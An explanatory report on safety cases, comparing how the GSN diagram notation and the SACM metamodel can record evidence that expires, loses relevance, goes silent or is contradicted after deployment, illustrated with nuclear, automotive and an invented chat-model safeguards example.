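# Representing safety arguments whose evidence changes after an AI system is deployed

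## What are safety cases, GSN and SACM?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military equipment, aircraft and railways. In many of these industries, regulators review the safety case before they approve a system.

A traditional safety case is a document finished before the system goes into service. This suits AI systems badly because, after deployment, test results go out of date, the conditions under which engineers gathered them change, and use brings in new data, some of which may count against the original argument. The language used to write the argument partly determines whether anyone can record those changes. The two main standards for representing safety arguments are the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language, and the Structured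 Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a data model that software can read.

### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is an assurance case about safety, though assurance cases can cover any property a system should have, including security. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is the British body that maintains GSN. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The application and environment matter because nobody can show that a system is safe in all circumstances. For example, a safety case for signalling equipment on a quiet branch line does not show whether the same equipment would be safe on a metro.

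A safety case has three parts: a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim at the top is a statement that is either true or false, such as "System X is acceptably safe to operate". The evidence at the bottom includes test reports, analyses and records of past operation. The argument links the two, and SCSC defines it as a connected series of claims meant to establish the overall claim. It is needed because evidence rarely bears directly on the top claim. For example, a valve closing in all 10,000 trials is a reason to think a plant is safe only once someone has explained what the valve prevents and why the trials resemble real use.

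The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 requires the same parts, plus explicit assumptions, but does not set requirements for their quality. According to the scope statement in BSI's *Systems and software engineering*, its requirements concern the existence and structure of the contents, so a weak argument could meet them. GSN has the same limit. A GSN diagram shows what its author asserts, and SCSC states explicitly that drawing one does not make the argument true, so the reader still has to judge the argument.

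### The symbols of GSN

Engineers used to write safety arguments in ordinary prose. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) write in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that this prose was often unclear, that cross-references interrupted the argument, and that developers, assessors and regulators could interpret the same argument differently. GSN replaces the prose with a diagram made from six core symbols and two kinds of arrow.

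In GSN, a *goal* is a rectangle that contains a claim, which is a statement the author puts forward as true. SCSC gives the example "System X can tolerate single component failures". The name misleads newcomers because it suggests an ambition. Each goal must hold a single proposition, written as a full sentence.

A *solution* is a circle that refers to an item of evidence, for instance "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". A fault tree is an analysis of the combinations of faults that would lead to a hazard. The text of a solution must be a noun phrase because it is a reference to evidence, not a claim.

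A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram between a goal and the goals beneath it, describes the reasoning that connects them, such as "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards". It explains the step without changing its meaning, which is that the upper goal is true if all the lower goals are.

The remaining symbols sit to the side of a goal or strategy. A *context*, which has rounded ends, gives a definition or limits the scope of that goal or strategy, as in "All identified system hazards". An *assumption*, an oval marked with an A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "All credible hazards have been identified". A *justification*, an oval marked with a J, gives the author's reason for choosing a claim or a line of argument, such as an industry standard that permits it.

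A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, while a context or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath that element. If an assumption near the top of a large diagram turns out to be false, everything below it therefore loses a condition the author was relying on.

The two arrows are *supported by*, with a solid head, and *in context of*, with a hollow one. A *supported by* arrow may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An *in context of* arrow may run from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. An *in context of* arrow cannot start at a solution, so an author who wants to record an assumption about a piece of evidence has to attach it to the claim or strategy above.

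A small example diagram has four elements. A rectangle at the top, G1, reads "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated". A solid-headed arrow runs down from G1 to a circle, Sn1, which reads "Fault tree for Hazard H1". Two hollow-headed arrows also run from G1. The left one leads to a context, C1, "Hazard log of System X", where a reader can look up what H1 is. The right one leads to an assumption, A1, "Component failures are independent of one another".

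The diagram represents the claim that the fault tree is enough to show that H1 is under control, provided that components fail independently. Fault-tree calculations often multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, which gives the right answer only if one failure does not make another more likely. A reviewer who suspects that two pumps share a power supply can challenge assumption A1 directly. In a full safety case, G1 would be one of many goals, one per hazard, under a strategy that links them to a top goal about System X as a whole.

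The standard also uses a hollow diamond under a goal or strategy to mark a line of argument not yet developed. Version 3 added ways to draw challenges to an argument and to record confidence in it.

### Why a diagram also needs a data model

To a computer, the diagram above may be only shapes with words in them. The circle Sn1 names a fault tree but does not link to the file. If an engineer revises the fault tree and the result gets worse, Sn1 looks the same. Wei and colleagues identify this as a gap in GSN itself, because authors describe evidence in natural language and the notation has no built-in way to trace that description to the actual item. *ACCESS* (2024), a later paper on assurance cases for safety-critical systems, starts from the same problem and describes an assurance case as "not a self-contained document".

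File formats are also a problem. A metamodel defines which kinds of element a model may contain and how they may be linked, and any program that stores GSN as data needs one. In 2019 GSN had no standard metamodel, so toolmakers wrote their own, and an argument built in one tool might not open properly in another. Wei and colleagues cite a survey that found 32 tools with support for GSN, most of which did not treat the argument as structured data. SCSC has since published a metamodel for GSN that shows how it relates to SACM, but toolmakers still have to adopt it.

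Once an argument is stored as data, software can do things with it that are tedious or impossible with a drawing. It can check the argument against the rules of the notation and flag, for example, a strategy that rests directly on a solution. It can also generate a report, or join the safety cases of two components when a manufacturer combines them into one product. Wei and colleagues also envisaged a more ambitious use, in which systems check while running whether the evidence in their own safety cases still holds.

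They describe themselves as the principal contributors to SACM and the originators of GSN, and they encourage people to use SACM because it can express more, so they are not neutral judges. But their criticism of the missing link to evidence is easy to check against the GSN standard, where a core solution consists of an identifier and a short text.

### SACM's packages and elements

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium that also maintains the software-design language UML, publishes SACM. SACM is a shared data model that lets different tools exchange models. OMG's conformance rules require a tool that claims to support interchange to be able to import and export valid models in a common file format.

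SACM represents a safety case as an AssuranceCasePackage, which contains three kinds of package. An ArgumentPackage holds the claims and the links between them. An ArtifactPackage holds records of the evidence and how it was produced. An "artifact" is any distinct unit of data in the case, such as a fault tree, a hazard log or a test report. A TerminologyPackage holds the vocabulary.

Wei and colleagues use the last of these to break up the sentence "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated". "Hazard" becomes a category, "sufficiently mitigated" a stock expression, and "H1" a term that can carry a reference to the entry for H1 in the hazard log. Software can follow that reference to find out which hazard the sentence is about, whereas the GSN rectangle contains only the characters "H1".

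Most of an argument consists of five elements, which OMG defines in the text of version 2.3 roughly as follows:

- Claim: a proposition, which can be true or false but never both at once.
- ArtifactReference: a citation, inside the argument, of an artifact that serves as evidence or background.
- AssertedInference: a link from one or more claims to the claim they are meant to establish.
- AssertedEvidence: a link from one or more cited artifacts to the claim they help to establish. Only an ArtifactReference may stand at its starting end.
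- AssertedContext: a link from a cited artifact, or from a claim that acts as a precondition, to the element whose meaning or scope depends on it.

The last three names include the word "Asserted" because in SACM a link is itself something the author asserts, and the author may be wrong about it. A reviewer might accept that the fault tree is sound and still doubt that it shows H1 to be under control. SACM can record this problem on the link itself, because links, like claims, carry a label for their state. OMG lists six values for the label. The default is "asserted", while "needsSupport" means the supporting argument is still to come, and "assumed" means the author takes the statement to be true without a supporting argument. A statement that needs no support is "axiomatic", one that counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned is "defeated", and one that takes its state from another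 statement it cites is "asCited".

SACM can also be used outside drawing tools. The University of York's *Isabelle/SACM* builds the metamodel into Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, so an author can link claims directly to formal verification results.

### From GSN to SACM

SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* describes the official translation in prose and includes an annex of code that performs it.

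| GSN | SACM |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim |
| Solution | ArtifactReference |
| Assumption | Claim declared "assumed" |
| Justification | Claim declared "axiomatic" |
| Context | Claim if it explains something, ArtifactReference if it points to a document |
| Strategy | ArgumentReasoning (a note attached to a link) |
| Supported by, from goal to goal | AssertedInference |
| Supported by, from goal to solution | AssertedEvidence |
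| In context of | AssertedContext |

The prose and the code differ in places. In the prose, every *supported by* arrow becomes an AssertedInference, as in the worked illustration in SCSC's *SACM 2.1 Argumentation Example*. The code, like the table, separates arrows that end at a goal from arrows that end at a solution. The code is the better guide because it matches SACM's division between inference and evidence.

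The arrows also change direction. A GSN arrow runs from a claim to its support and means "is supported by", while a SACM link runs from the support to the claim. Converting GSN to SACM without swapping the ends of each arrow would therefore present the plant's safety as evidence for the test report. When a change in evidence causes a problem, the problem spreads up towards the top claim, so tracing it means following SACM's links forwards or GSN's arrows backwards.

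The translation turns the four-element diagram into two Claims (G1, which is asserted, and A1, which is assumed) and two ArtifactReferences (Sn1 and C1). One AssertedEvidence link runs from Sn1 to G1, and two AssertedContext links run to G1 from C1 and A1. This preserves the whole argument, but the fault tree is still missing. The conversion code copies a solution's name and description but leaves empty the SACM field that would connect it to an artifact, so someone still has to fill in that field for the fault tree.

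Sources differ slightly on how closely GSN and SACM correspond. SCSC treats GSN as one implementation of SACM's argument package and holds that GSN diagrams translate fully. OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, written by the drafters of the next SACM version, calls GSN "a notation but not a modeling language" and says it has no one-to-one correspondence with SACM. Both sources accept that SACM can capture every GSN concept, so the disagreement has little practical effect on arguments first written in GSN, but material first written in SACM may have no equivalent GSN symbol.

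### Origins and current versions

Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Users in industry and universities worked from 2007 to 2011 to agree on a standard, and published version 1 in November 2011. Version 2 followed in January 2018 with clarifications and minor corrections. Version 3, published in May 2021, made larger changes and is the current version.

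OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2012) combined two separate OMG specifications, one for arguments and one for evidence, into a draft of SACM. This is probably why arguments and artifacts are still in separate packages. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 1.0, from January 2013, as the first version. Version 2.0 changed the specification significantly in March 2018, and a year later some tools that advertised SACM support still used the older version. The official GSN translation refers to version 2.1, from April 2020, but all the SACM elements in the table above have the same names in version 2.3.

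The current version of SACM is 2.3, dated October 2023. In September 2026, OMG released a beta of version 2.4 that revises parts of the model. The beta is for information only, so a toolmaker who wants to comply with SACM still has to follow 2.3.

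## How does evidence change after deployment, and what must a notation record?

Much of a traditional safety case consists of predictions, for instance about how often parts will fail and how operators will behave. Once the system is in service, engineers find out whether those predictions were correct. For this reason, Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, consider it "almost inevitable" that a safety case will need updating, even if the system and the regulations stay the same.

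### Five kinds of change

After deployment, evidence can expire, a condition it relied on can fail, new data can arrive, counter-evidence can appear, or a data source can stop producing data. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, worked out what the operator of a self-driving car would have to monitor to know that the car's safety case still held. They examined each element of the argument and asked what could happen on the road to defeat it. The nine monitors they identified include an example of each of these five kinds of change.

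| Kind of change | Example from the self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Evidence reaches a date | More than six months have passed since the last camera calibration |
| A condition fails | The car is running a version of the object-detection software that nobody has approved |
| New data arrive | The fleet reports how many pedestrians it failed to detect per 1,000 miles |
| Counter-evidence appears | Someone finds an error in the object-detection software |
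| A data source falls silent | The lidar, a laser sensor, stops sending output |

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy treat all of these changes as counter-evidence, but different changes justify different conclusions. An out-of-date calibration shows only that nobody has checked the camera lately, not that the camera is inaccurate. Expiry is also the only change that engineers can predict to the day, so software needs only a clock to detect it.

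When a condition fails, the evidence may still be accurate, but about something else. Tests of last year's software remain a correct record of last year's software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they cite, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

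Suppose safe software passes a test with probability 0.9 and unsafe software with probability 0.1. A pass then scores 0.8. If the developer replaces the software, the old pass may be equally likely whether the new software is safe or unsafe, in which case it scores 0. Bloomfield and Rushby also reach 0 in an example where engineers had validated a testing method on a previous version of a system and the requirements had since changed "a little". They mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula and use it to ask whether old evidence is still relevant.

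Conditions can also fail gradually. Kelly and McDermid describe British trains that sound a buzzer when the driver passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers take notice. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false at no identifiable date, even though the equipment has not changed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, study a related problem, practical drift, in which operators relax safeguards to improve performance, without accidents that would alert them to the risk.

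New data can strengthen an argument as well as weaken it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set their alarm at a rate of missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing. Because the car had done better in testing than the safety requirement demanded, it could set off the alarm and still meet the requirement. The alarm means that the test results may no longer describe the car's performance, and that somebody should find out why. A confirmed software error is more serious because it directly contradicts the claim that the design contains no hazardous errors.

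A lack of reports is the easiest change to misread. If a fleet of cars reports no missed pedestrians, the cars may have detected everyone, or the reporting system may have failed. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) addresses this by attaching a condition to the evidence, such as that a monitoring signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps.

### Finding what a change affects

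When Kelly and McDermid discussed maintenance with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, they found that the engineers had trouble tracing the indirect effects of a change through prose safety cases, whose authors often left assumptions unwritten. Kelly and McDermid's solution was to follow the arrows in a GSN diagram. Their method has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has happened that could challenge the safety case.
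2. Find the GSN element that it challenges and mark it with a cross.
3. Follow the arrows to find everything else it could affect.
4. Decide how to respond.
5. Repair the argument, starting at the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

Steps 1 to 3 are the damage phase, and steps 4 and 5 are the recovery phase. Engineers may have to repeat the steps several times, because a design change that repairs one part of the argument can damage another.

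In step 3, if a goal, strategy or solution changes, the engineer must question its links to the elements above, below and beside it. If a context or assumption changes, the engineer must question the whole part of the argument it applies to. These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They identify everything a change could affect, and the engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reasons for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide a real consequence.

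The main example is a nuclear reactor whose shutdown system must respond in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineer puts a cross on the analysis results and follows the arrows up to the 2.7-second claim, and from there to the 5-second claim. The tests still support the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare, but the argument for it is weaker. The engineer can accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, or run the analysis again on a corrected tool. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineer must reword the 2.7-second claim but can keep the 5-second claim as it is.

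The example also shows two ways to make an argument more robust. One is to leave a margin between what the evidence shows and what the claim requires, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. The other is to support a claim with independent kinds of evidence, so that a single flaw cannot invalidate all of it.

Kelly and McDermid point out some of the method's limits themselves. GSN has no arrow between two pieces of evidence, so an engineer who revises a table of component failures has to remember that a fault tree uses the same figures. Kelly and McDermid also found software support vital for all but trivial examples. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) later proposed highlighting some of the affected parts automatically. More fundamentally, step 2 cannot start until a person has noticed the change. A cross on a diagram also doesn't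 show when the problem began or who is dealing with it.

### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, wanted engineers to manage safety before an incident forced them to. By Denney and Pai's later account, this was the first proposal to connect safety monitoring to actions that modify the argument. Kelly and McDermid had also called for routine monitoring, but in their method an engineer waits until a problem has occurred to work out which element of the argument it affects, whereas in a dynamic safety case the engineer links problems to elements in advance.

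The 2015 paper sets out three principles, which are to keep recalculating confidence and revising the reasoning during operation, to make the safety case more formal so that software can process it, and to divide the work between software and people. In its lifecycle, engineers repeat four activities for as long as the system is in use. They identify where the safety case is uncertain, monitor data that bear on the uncertainty, analyse what the data mean for the claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument. The paper gives an aviation example and lists what a formal version would need, so it is more a research programme than a finished method.

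The idea has since spread. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney says that a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities". *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work alongside people, divides the task into three questions: whether engineers can monitor a safety case, assess it and update it. In *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, Diemert (2026) reports that people increasingly view assurance cases as dynamic models used for decisions before and during operation.

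### Should a safety case change in service?

Denney, Menzies and Pai also describe a traditional view, which they do not share and do not attribute to anyone. It holds that a safety case exists to establish enough confidence to approve a system, and that if the argument needs updating once the system is in operation, it was invalid to begin with. This view has some merit, because an approval means little if the developer can rewrite the reasons for it afterwards, and an estimate that experience refutes may already have been wrong when the regulator accepted it.

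Bloomfield and Rushby propose their framework partly to support continuous, incremental assurance, although their standard for a justified safety case, which they call indefeasibility, can seem to support the traditional view. The standard requires engineers to deal with every doubt they have identified and to leave no credible doubt that would change the conclusion, so an assumption that fails a month after approval looks like a doubt that someone should have raised. However, the standard allows doubts to remain if engineers have examined and consciously accepted them.

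Hawkins and Ryan Conmy distinguish predictions in a safety case that were wrong all along from those that were correct at deployment and became incorrect later, which answers most of the objection. For example, "The car is running approved software" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without there being any mistake in Monday's argument. The traditional view therefore holds for revisions that correct an error, but not for those that follow a change in the world. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adds that developers of machine-learning systems never fully understand the conditions of use, so an argument could always become invalid over time.

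Narrow claims are good practice, but they do not remove the need for monitoring. A defender of the traditional view could reply that the author should have written "the car is safe while it runs version 7", which stays true after an update. However, the claim then no longer covers the car on the road, and the operator still needs to know when that happened.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*. They hold that an argument should never be invalid after deployment, but they expect safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, to reveal that an argument needs updating. One of their examples is an automated lorry that must recognise heavy snowfall because it cannot drive safely in it. If the lorry too often fails to recognise snow, the developer may decide the threshold was badly chosen and adjust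 it. Or the developer may have to change the sensors or restrict where the lorry drives, and then change the structure of the argument to match.

Adjusting the threshold is sometimes correct, especially early on, when developers know little about what is normal. It also makes cheating easy, because a developer who raises the threshold after every breach will always have an argument that looks valid. A reviewer can tell the difference only by seeing the old thresholds and the reasons for changing them.

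A different objection is that safety cases are the wrong tool once a system is in operation. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, attribute this view to Acfield and Weaver, who prefer bow-tie diagrams. These show the barriers between a hazard's causes and its consequences. Fenn and colleagues accept that operators need something simpler than a design-time argument, but argue that a list of barriers does not explain how each one contributes to safety. They propose a separate operational argument with explicit links to the design-time one.

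Nobody can settle these disputes with accident figures. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little serious research on whether safety cases of any kind improve safety. The argument for revising them after deployment therefore rests on the reasoning above, which is strong for systems that change often and weaker for those that hardly change.

### Seven needs

To represent changing evidence, a notation has to record seven things. The list is meant for comparing notations and does not come from any standard.

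1. **Data link:** a connection from a claim or piece of evidence to the file or live data behind it. Without one, the diagram looks the same after the data change.
2. **Validity period:** the span of time for which someone may rely on a claim or piece of evidence. Without one, old evidence looks as good as new.
3. **Validity condition:** a state of the world or system that must hold, such as a software version. Without one, tests of one version go on supporting claims about the next.
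4. **"Not known" status:** a label for a claim that has lost its support but that nobody has shown to be false. Without it, the author has to present missing data as either good news or bad news.
5. **Propagation rule:** a rule for how a change in one element alters the status of those that rest on it. Without one, a piece of evidence can fail while the top claim still appears sound.
6. **History:** a record of what each element's status was, when it changed and why. Reviewers need it to distinguish a reasonable decision on old information from a mistake, and to notice thresholds that keep moving.
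7. **Response with an owner:** an action to take when an element fails, and a person or organisation responsible for taking it. Recording a problem protects nobody until someone acts on it.

Some of this already exists outside the notations. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for each challenge to a safety case, with fields for its version, date, status, trigger and reviewers, and for how to monitor or reduce the problem. These fields cover much of the history, but the reviewers are not necessarily the people who must act. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also want a named organisation to collect the monitoring data. For a self-driving car, collecting it could involve the manufacturer, the fleet owner and independent garages. Possible responses include lowering the speed limit, banning the car from certain roads and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet.

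### An example: safeguards on a chat model

In this example, all the names, dates and numbers are invented. A developer offers a chat model to the public and claims: "The model's safeguards keep serious misuse below the agreed limit." The claim has three supports:

- A test report dated 1 March, which is good for 180 days and applies only to version 4.1 of the model.
- A weekly monitoring feed with a threshold of 1 confirmed case of serious misuse per 100,000 conversations.
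- An assumption that no publicly known bypass works, where a bypass is a way of getting round the safeguards.

In most weeks, the only change is that new data arrive. If users have 2 million conversations in a week, the developer can confirm up to 20 cases before the feed crosses its threshold. Four other events then take place.

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Someone publishes a bypass | Counter-evidence appears |
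| 1 June | Version 4.2 replaces version 4.1 | A condition fails |
| One week in July | The monitoring feed is silent | A data source falls silent |
| 28 August | The test report expires | Evidence reaches a date |

On 10 May, the test report and the feed are the same as the day before, but the claim can no longer rely on an assumption it needs. The published bypass is at first only a challenge to that assumption, so the assumption's status is "not known" until the developer tries the bypass. If the bypass works, the assumption is defeated.

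When version 4.2 replaces version 4.1 on 1 June, the test report becomes irrelevant to the model in use, though not wrong. If the developer went back to version 4.1 a week later, the report would be relevant again. The switch also reopens the question of the bypass, which worked on version 4.1 but may not work on version 4.2.

If the developer has run no new tests by July, the feed is the only current evidence, so the week without data leaves the claim with none. A program that treats a missing number as zero would wrongly record no misuse that week. The accurate status is "not known", since nobody has shown that misuse rose.

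The expiry on 28 August is the easiest event to detect, but it matters least. The report has not applied to the model in use since 1 June, so a notation that records expiry dates but not versions would flag the problem almost three months late. The expiry only stops the developer from going back to version 4.1 and relying on the old tests.

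## What can standard GSN say about changing evidence?

GSN version 3 can represent the chat model's safety case well on the day the developer finishes it. Later events are harder to represent because a GSN diagram shows an argument at one moment. SCSC asks authors to make the diagram reflect the true state of the evidence and reasoning "at the time of writing", and no GSN symbol has a field for a date or a live measurement. Authors can still write dates and conditions in words, and since 2021 they can also show challenges to an argument in the diagram.

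### The chat model as a GSN diagram

If the test report and the monitoring feed support the top claim directly, a reviewer cannot later strike out the report's link and leave the feed's in place, because SCSC treats the arrows from a goal to several solutions as a single, indivisible link. Where several lower goals support a goal, SCSC's remedy is to insert a strategy and challenge that. This remedy does not work for the report and the feed because they are solutions, and a strategy cannot rest directly on solutions.

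Giving each piece of evidence its own goal avoids the problem. SCSC recommends this anyway, since it shows what each piece contributes. The diagram then has ten elements:

| Element | Text | Hangs from |
|---|---|---|
| G1, goal | The model's safeguards keep serious misuse below the agreed limit | (top) |
| C1, context | Agreed limit on serious misuse | G1 |
| A1, assumption | No publicly known bypass works | G1 |
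| S1, strategy | Argument by testing and by monitoring | G1 |
| G2, goal | The deployed model passed the misuse tests | S1 |
| A2, assumption | The deployed model is version 4.1 | G2 |
| C2, context | The test report is valid until 28 August | G2 |
| Sn1, solution | Test report of 1 March | G2 |
| G3, goal | Confirmed serious misuse is at or below 1 case per 100,000 conversations | S1 |
| Sn2, solution | Weekly monitoring feed | G3 |

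A2 is attached to G2 because an assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to. If A2 were attached to S1, it would also cover the monitoring feed, which counts misuse whichever version is running. C2 is about the test report, but GSN doesn't allow a link from a solution to a context, so C2 has to be attached to G2 as well.

### Marks for missing support and for confidence

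In GSN, a hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy as undeveloped, which suits support that is planned but not yet in place. For example, G2 could have had a diamond before the developer ran the misuse tests. The diamond is less suited to support that has been lost. If the developer deleted an expired report and put a diamond under G2, readers could not tell whether the tests had gone out of date or had never been run. Authors also cannot put a diamond on a solution, so they cannot use it to show that the feed itself has stopped sending data.

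Version 3 also introduced the assurance claim point, a small black square with a label. The label leads to a separate argument for having confidence in that part of the diagram. The square can be placed on a link, or on an element that refers to a document or data, such as a solution. The separate argument may be another goal, another part of the safety case or a paragraph of text.

SCSC illustrates claim points with an invented insulin pump, whose safety case refers to the pump's design documents. A square on the reference leads to an argument that the documents are trustworthy, including that they are the correct version. A square on the link leads to an argument that they are appropriate, meaning that they describe the pump the patient actually uses. The documents would be wrong for any pump that a patient had altered, which might happen. SCSC addresses this in the argument by stating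 that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it and raise an alarm.

The pump's documents therefore depend on a condition that can fail in service, and a live check monitors that condition. However, the diagram is not connected to the alarm, so the square and the argument behind it would look the same if the alarm went off.

In the chat model's diagram, a claim point on the link between G2 and Sn1 could lead to an argument that the tests are relevant to the model in use. Another, on Sn2, could lead to an argument that the feed is reliable, with a claim such as "The feed has delivered data every week". A reviewer could then question these specific arguments, but the claim points would not show whether the answers had changed.

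### Challenges and crosses

The dialectic extension, also new in version 3, lets authors show objections in the diagram. A dashed arrow with an open head, called *challenges*, runs from an ordinary goal or solution to the disputed part of the argument, which can be any element or link, including another challenge. A cross over an element or link marks it as defeated, which SCSC defines as no longer valid.

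The dialectic extension was mainly a response to bias. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes, connects the extension to criticisms by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft. The group's companion handbook, *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), presents dialectic argument mainly as a way for authors to question a safety case while they write it, but also recommends it for reviews.

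The handbook suggests that challenges could help with services that change often, where arguments for the safety of each small change can be weak. It also draws on *Six Honest Serving Men for Today (Dialectic Argumentation for Assurance Cases)* (Chinneck and Oakshott, 2021), which examined two accidents involving new technology. A systematic challenge might have revealed weaknesses that included a failure to accommodate changes in the operating environment. But the handbook describes the use of dialectics in assurance cases as "relatively immature and lacking in public domain examples of real world use".

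### The four events in the diagram

GSN handles the bypass best. On 10 May, the developer can add a goal, CG1, "The published bypass works on version 4.1", and draw a dashed arrow from it to A1. Under SCSC's rules, a challenge from a claim puts its target in doubt, and the challenge is complete only when evidence supports that claim. Once the developer has tried the bypass and found that it works, they add the results as a solution under CG1 and put a cross on A1.

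Between those two steps, A1 has a challenge but no cross, which comes close to the "not known" status. In a worked example in SCSC's guidance, however, a challenge defeats its target as soon as it is drawn. SCSC allows either convention, so a reader has to know which one a diagram uses.

The switch to version 4.2 on 1 June makes A2 false. An engineer who notices can add the release record as counter-evidence and cross out A2. Crossing out the test report would be a mistake, because it is still an accurate record of version 4.1. SCSC warns against challenging sound evidence when the problem is how the argument uses it. It also tells reviewers to question the relevance of tests on an earlier version of software. In both cases, a person has to compare the version number in the box with the version in use.

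The update also reopens the question of the bypass. The developer can show this by challenging the arrow from CG1 to A1. GSN is less suited to showing a return to version 4.1 a week later. SCSC restores a defeated element by defeating the challenge against it, but this challenge was correct when the developer drew it and has since stopped applying. Marking it with a cross would make it look like a mistake. The developer could instead erase the challenge, but then the diagram would no longer show that version 4.2 was in use.

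When the feed stops delivering data in July, the circle Sn2 looks the same. If an assurance claim point leads to a claim that the feed has delivered data every week, the developer could challenge that claim. But G3 also needs a mark, and each option is misleading or ambiguous. With no mark, G3 appears to hold. With a cross, it appears to have been refuted, and with a diamond, it appears that the developer has not yet built the argument. An open challenge without a cross is the best choice, provided readers know the convention.

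The diagram does not change on 28 August. C2 still contains the correct date, and readers have to check it against a calendar. An engineer could add a challenge reading "The test report has expired", but only after noticing the date, so the challenge would record the expiry but not help anyone notice it.

### After something is defeated

In the binding part of the standard, SCSC defines the cross that marks a defeated element, explains where challenges may point and asks authors to choose those targets carefully, but does not specify what happens to the rest of the argument. Only the non-binding guidance covers how defeat spreads. There, SCSC calls it "a matter for expert judgement" and considers it more likely that authors will restructure the argument instead.

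SCSC works through two cases. In the first, a challenge defeats the strategy linking a goal to the two goals below it. The experts decide that the upper goal is still true, so they do not mark it with a cross. The goal now has no support, however, and the author must fix this in the final diagram. In the second, counter-evidence defeats one of several goals under a higher goal. The experts decide that the remaining goals are enough, although the argument is now weaker. GSN has no symbol for a weaker argument, and SCSC suggests recording the reasons for such decisions in the text accompanying the diagram.

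Developers have the same freedom with the chat model. Once the bypass has defeated A1, one developer might cross out G1 because it depended on the assumption that no bypass worked. Another might keep G1 because the feed still shows little misuse. Both diagrams would follow the standard. The argument's structure does not determine which choice is right either, because under SCSC's definitions it shows that G2 and G3 together are meant to be enough to establish G1, but not whether G3 alone would be enough.

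Leaving room for judgement helps avoid rejecting claims that still have support. In Kelly and McDermid's reactor example, crossing out everything above a defeated element would have meant rejecting the 5-second claim, which the tests still supported. Under their method, engineers only question those elements. But the standard has no mark for "check this again", so a goal that experts have reviewed and kept looks the same as one that nobody has reconsidered. OntoGSN, a version of GSN that software can reason about, adds its own rules.

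Drawing tools can leave authors to decide which elements are defeated. *Dialectic Extension*, a page of documentation for the tool gsn2x, shows authors typing "defeated: true" next to each element that should have a cross. The page reproduces SCSC's main example, in which counter-challenges restore two defeated goals, G2 and G5. Its version includes the counter-challenges but still marks both goals as defeated. This is probably an oversight, which is easy to make when authors have to update every cross by hand.

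### Versions, tables and wording

SCSC leaves most record-keeping to configuration management, the practice of tracking which versions of documents and products belong together. It warns against making each module of a large argument cite specific versions of the modules that support it. A change to one module would force changes to all the linked documents, and modules that support each other could trigger revisions in a circle. SCSC instead suggests a single index that lists a matching set of module versions, called a baseline, and links that set to a baseline of the product.

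This would work well for some of the chat model's changes. The developer could keep one baseline for version 4.1 and create another for version 4.2, and someone should then notice that the new one has no test report. Going back to version 4.1 would mean going back to its baseline. But a baseline helps only when the developer releases something, and the bypass, the silent feed and the expiry date all change the strength of the argument without a new release.

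Another feature of version 3, the template, comes closer to a data link. A template is a piece of argument with blanks and a table of values to fill them. SCSC designed templates for repetitive arguments, such as one that covers many software hazards, and its Assurance Case Working Group says in its slides that it hopes tools will fill in the blanks automatically. If a developer used such a table for version numbers and dates, A2 would change on 1 June to "The deployed model is version 4.2". That sentence would be true, but the old test report would remain beside it without a warning.

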